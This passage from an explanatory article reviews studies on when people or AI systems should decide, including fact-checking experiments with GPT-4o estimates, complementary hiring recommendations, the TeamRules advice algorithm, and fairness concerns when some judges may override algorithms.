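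Agarwal and colleagues tested this on fact-checking. In July 2024, they asked 1,501 people in the US to judge 30 statements each, drawn from a database based on Wikipedia. Participants could search the internet, and they saw an estimate from GPT-4o, a leading language model at the time, of the probability that each statement was true. When the estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it. The curve relating people's accuracy to the estimate bent upwards, so the best policy was to let the AI decide when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, and to show people the estimate in all other cases.

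In September 2024, 2,000 new participants tried five policies. The figure for the AI alone comes from its estimates for the whole database.

| Who decides | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| People, with a rough version of the estimate (three levels) | 72.5% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
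| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

Selective discretion beat both full discretion (72.3%) and the equivalent of a mandate (73.3%). It also cut the time people spent from about 45 seconds per statement to 20, because they no longer looked at the clear cases. Showing them the estimate in the remaining cases added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. The first-stage predictions were all within 1.6 points of these results, which is good evidence that a designer can use the curve to choose between policies without trying each one.

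The participants' main problem was overconfidence in information they had found themselves. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their neglect of the AI's estimates would have added only 0.1. The radiologists in the earlier experiment, by contrast, mainly gave the AI too little weight. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs do the opposite.

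They also checked whether the AI should hand over different cases to stronger and weaker participants. Fitting the range separately to the stronger and weaker halves, split by earlier performance, would raise predicted accuracy by only about 0.3 points. Chan and colleagues' thresholds for individual radiologists also gained little. Both gains were small because moving a cutoff changes only borderline cases. Identifying skilled people may therefore matter much less once a rule sorts cases well. But the participants were amateurs on a task with no great experts, and a hospital with a few outstanding doctors might gain more.

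People should decide fewer cases when the AI is more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, and gave it internet access. They assumed that people would respond to its estimates as they had to GPT-4o's. The share of statements that people should decide fell from 45.5% to 13.9%. The AI alone would be right 86.4% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the best division of labour and 83.0% for full discretion.

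This curve would be harder to draw for bail, where nobody sees what a detained defendant would have done if released, than for fact-checking, where somebody has already established the truth. The central assumption is also more doubtful when the human and the AI study the same evidence, as when both read the same X-ray. And where the law reserves the final decision for a human, the authority can't leave any cases to the algorithm, even the clear ones.

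### Advice that people are meant to override

If people must make every decision, the designer can still choose what the algorithm recommends and when. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) starts from the fact that a recommendation matters only if it changes what someone does. A recommendation to hire has no effect on a manager who would have hired the applicant anyway, or on one who ignores it. So the algorithm should recommend hiring when that would be right for the applicants whose hiring depends on the recommendation, even if it would be wrong for most applicants about whom the algorithm has the same information.

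They tested the idea in an online hiring game with 1,083 people, who each decided whether to hire 25 imaginary applicants. The participants saw only the job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, labeled A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Someone who made perfect use of either the job or the personality type could get 76% of the decisions right.

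An ordinary predictive algorithm recommended hiring type-E applicants because most of them were good, but fewer than half of those outside engineering were. A "complementary" algorithm therefore recommended against type E, leaving participants to overrule it for engineers. Two other versions gave no recommendation for types B and C, where it was better to let participants use what they knew about the job.

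| Recommendations | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Predictive | 76.2% |
| Predictive, with none for types B and C | 78.8% |
| Complementary | 81.6% |
| Complementary, with none for types B and C | 80.1% |

The complementary algorithm did best, though its lead over the last version could be chance. But it would work badly as a mandate, because a firm that enforced its recommendations would reject the type-E engineers too, and only 72% of its decisions would be right. Before choosing an algorithm, an authority therefore has to decide whether people may override it. The authority also can't fairly judge a person's overrides by comparing her with an algorithm whose designers expected her to correct it.

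This was easier in the game than it would be at work, because participants knew exactly how good each kind of applicant was and one group was always good. Even so, 376 of the 961 people who received recommendations got a question about their algorithm wrong, and for them the differences between algorithms were mostly too noisy to distinguish from chance.

In practice, designers don't know which advice people will follow, so McLaughlin and Spiess propose learning from the mistakes people make without help. In the game, all the type-D applicants whom unaided participants rejected were good, so the algorithm should recommend hiring type D. Of the type-A applicants they hired, 43% were bad. If people followed advice at random, advising against type A would do more harm than good, so the algorithm should make no recommendation for that type. The method is cautious, since the most successful algorithm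 in the game did advise against type A and participants used that advice well. It also requires the firm to know how the applicants it rejected would have performed. The firm could instead try several sets of recommendations on randomly chosen applicants and keep whichever worked best for each type.

Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, fit the advice to one person. Their algorithm, TeamRules, uses a record of her decisions, her confidence in them and whether she accepted advice that contradicted her to estimate how likely she is to accept advice in a new case. It then builds a set of simple if-then rules that balances the errors the advice should prevent against the time she spends thinking about disagreements.

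Suppose advice would contradict a doctor in 100 cases and be right in 70 of them. If she accepts 80% of it, regardless of whether it is right, she makes 32 fewer errors, but if she accepts 10%, she makes only four fewer. A hospital that considers each disagreement a tenth as bad as an error should give the advice in the first situation but not the second. TeamRules gives advice only if the doctor is at least 50% likely to accept it.

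Wolczynski and colleagues tested TeamRules on three real datasets and two artificial ones, and it did better than similar rule-based methods even when its estimates of acceptance were imperfect. But the humans were simulated. People are also least likely to accept advice when they feel sure of themselves, and many are overconfident. So TeamRules would often give no advice to a doctor who was confident and wrong, which is where a mandate or a second opinion would help most.

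### Like cases under different rules

Suppose two defendants have identical files, but one appears before a judge who may override the algorithm and the other before a judge who must follow it. If only the second goes to jail, his lawyer can object that the court applied different rules to the same facts.

One reply is that full discretion already leads judges to decide identical cases differently. Suppose each judge who may override the algorithm does so in 18% of cases, independently of her colleagues. If all judges may override, two of them would decide identical cases differently about 30% of the time (2 × 0.18 × 0.82). If only one judge in ten may override, two judges drawn at random would differ about 4% of the time. Real judges would disagree less often, because they tend to override some of the same recommendations, but they would still treat people far more consistently under selective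 discretion than under full discretion.

This answers someone who wants to keep full discretion, but not someone who wants a mandate, because the two judges would never differ under a mandate. The court has to argue that the exempt judge's better decisions are worth some inequality. It can add that cases are assigned to judges at random, so everyone has the same chance of appearing before her. That may not satisfy a man in jail who learns that the court trusts another judge, but not his own, to correct the algorithm's mistakes.

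Rules that sort cases are less open to the objection, because everyone with the same score faces the same rule. But in the cases left to humans, the result still depends on who decides. Personalised advice has the same problem, though it is harder to see, because one doctor might get a warning that another doctor with an identical patient does not. A court that exempts some judges from following the algorithm could reduce the inequality by letting any defendant whom the algorithm would jail ask an exempt judge to review his case, if those judges have time.
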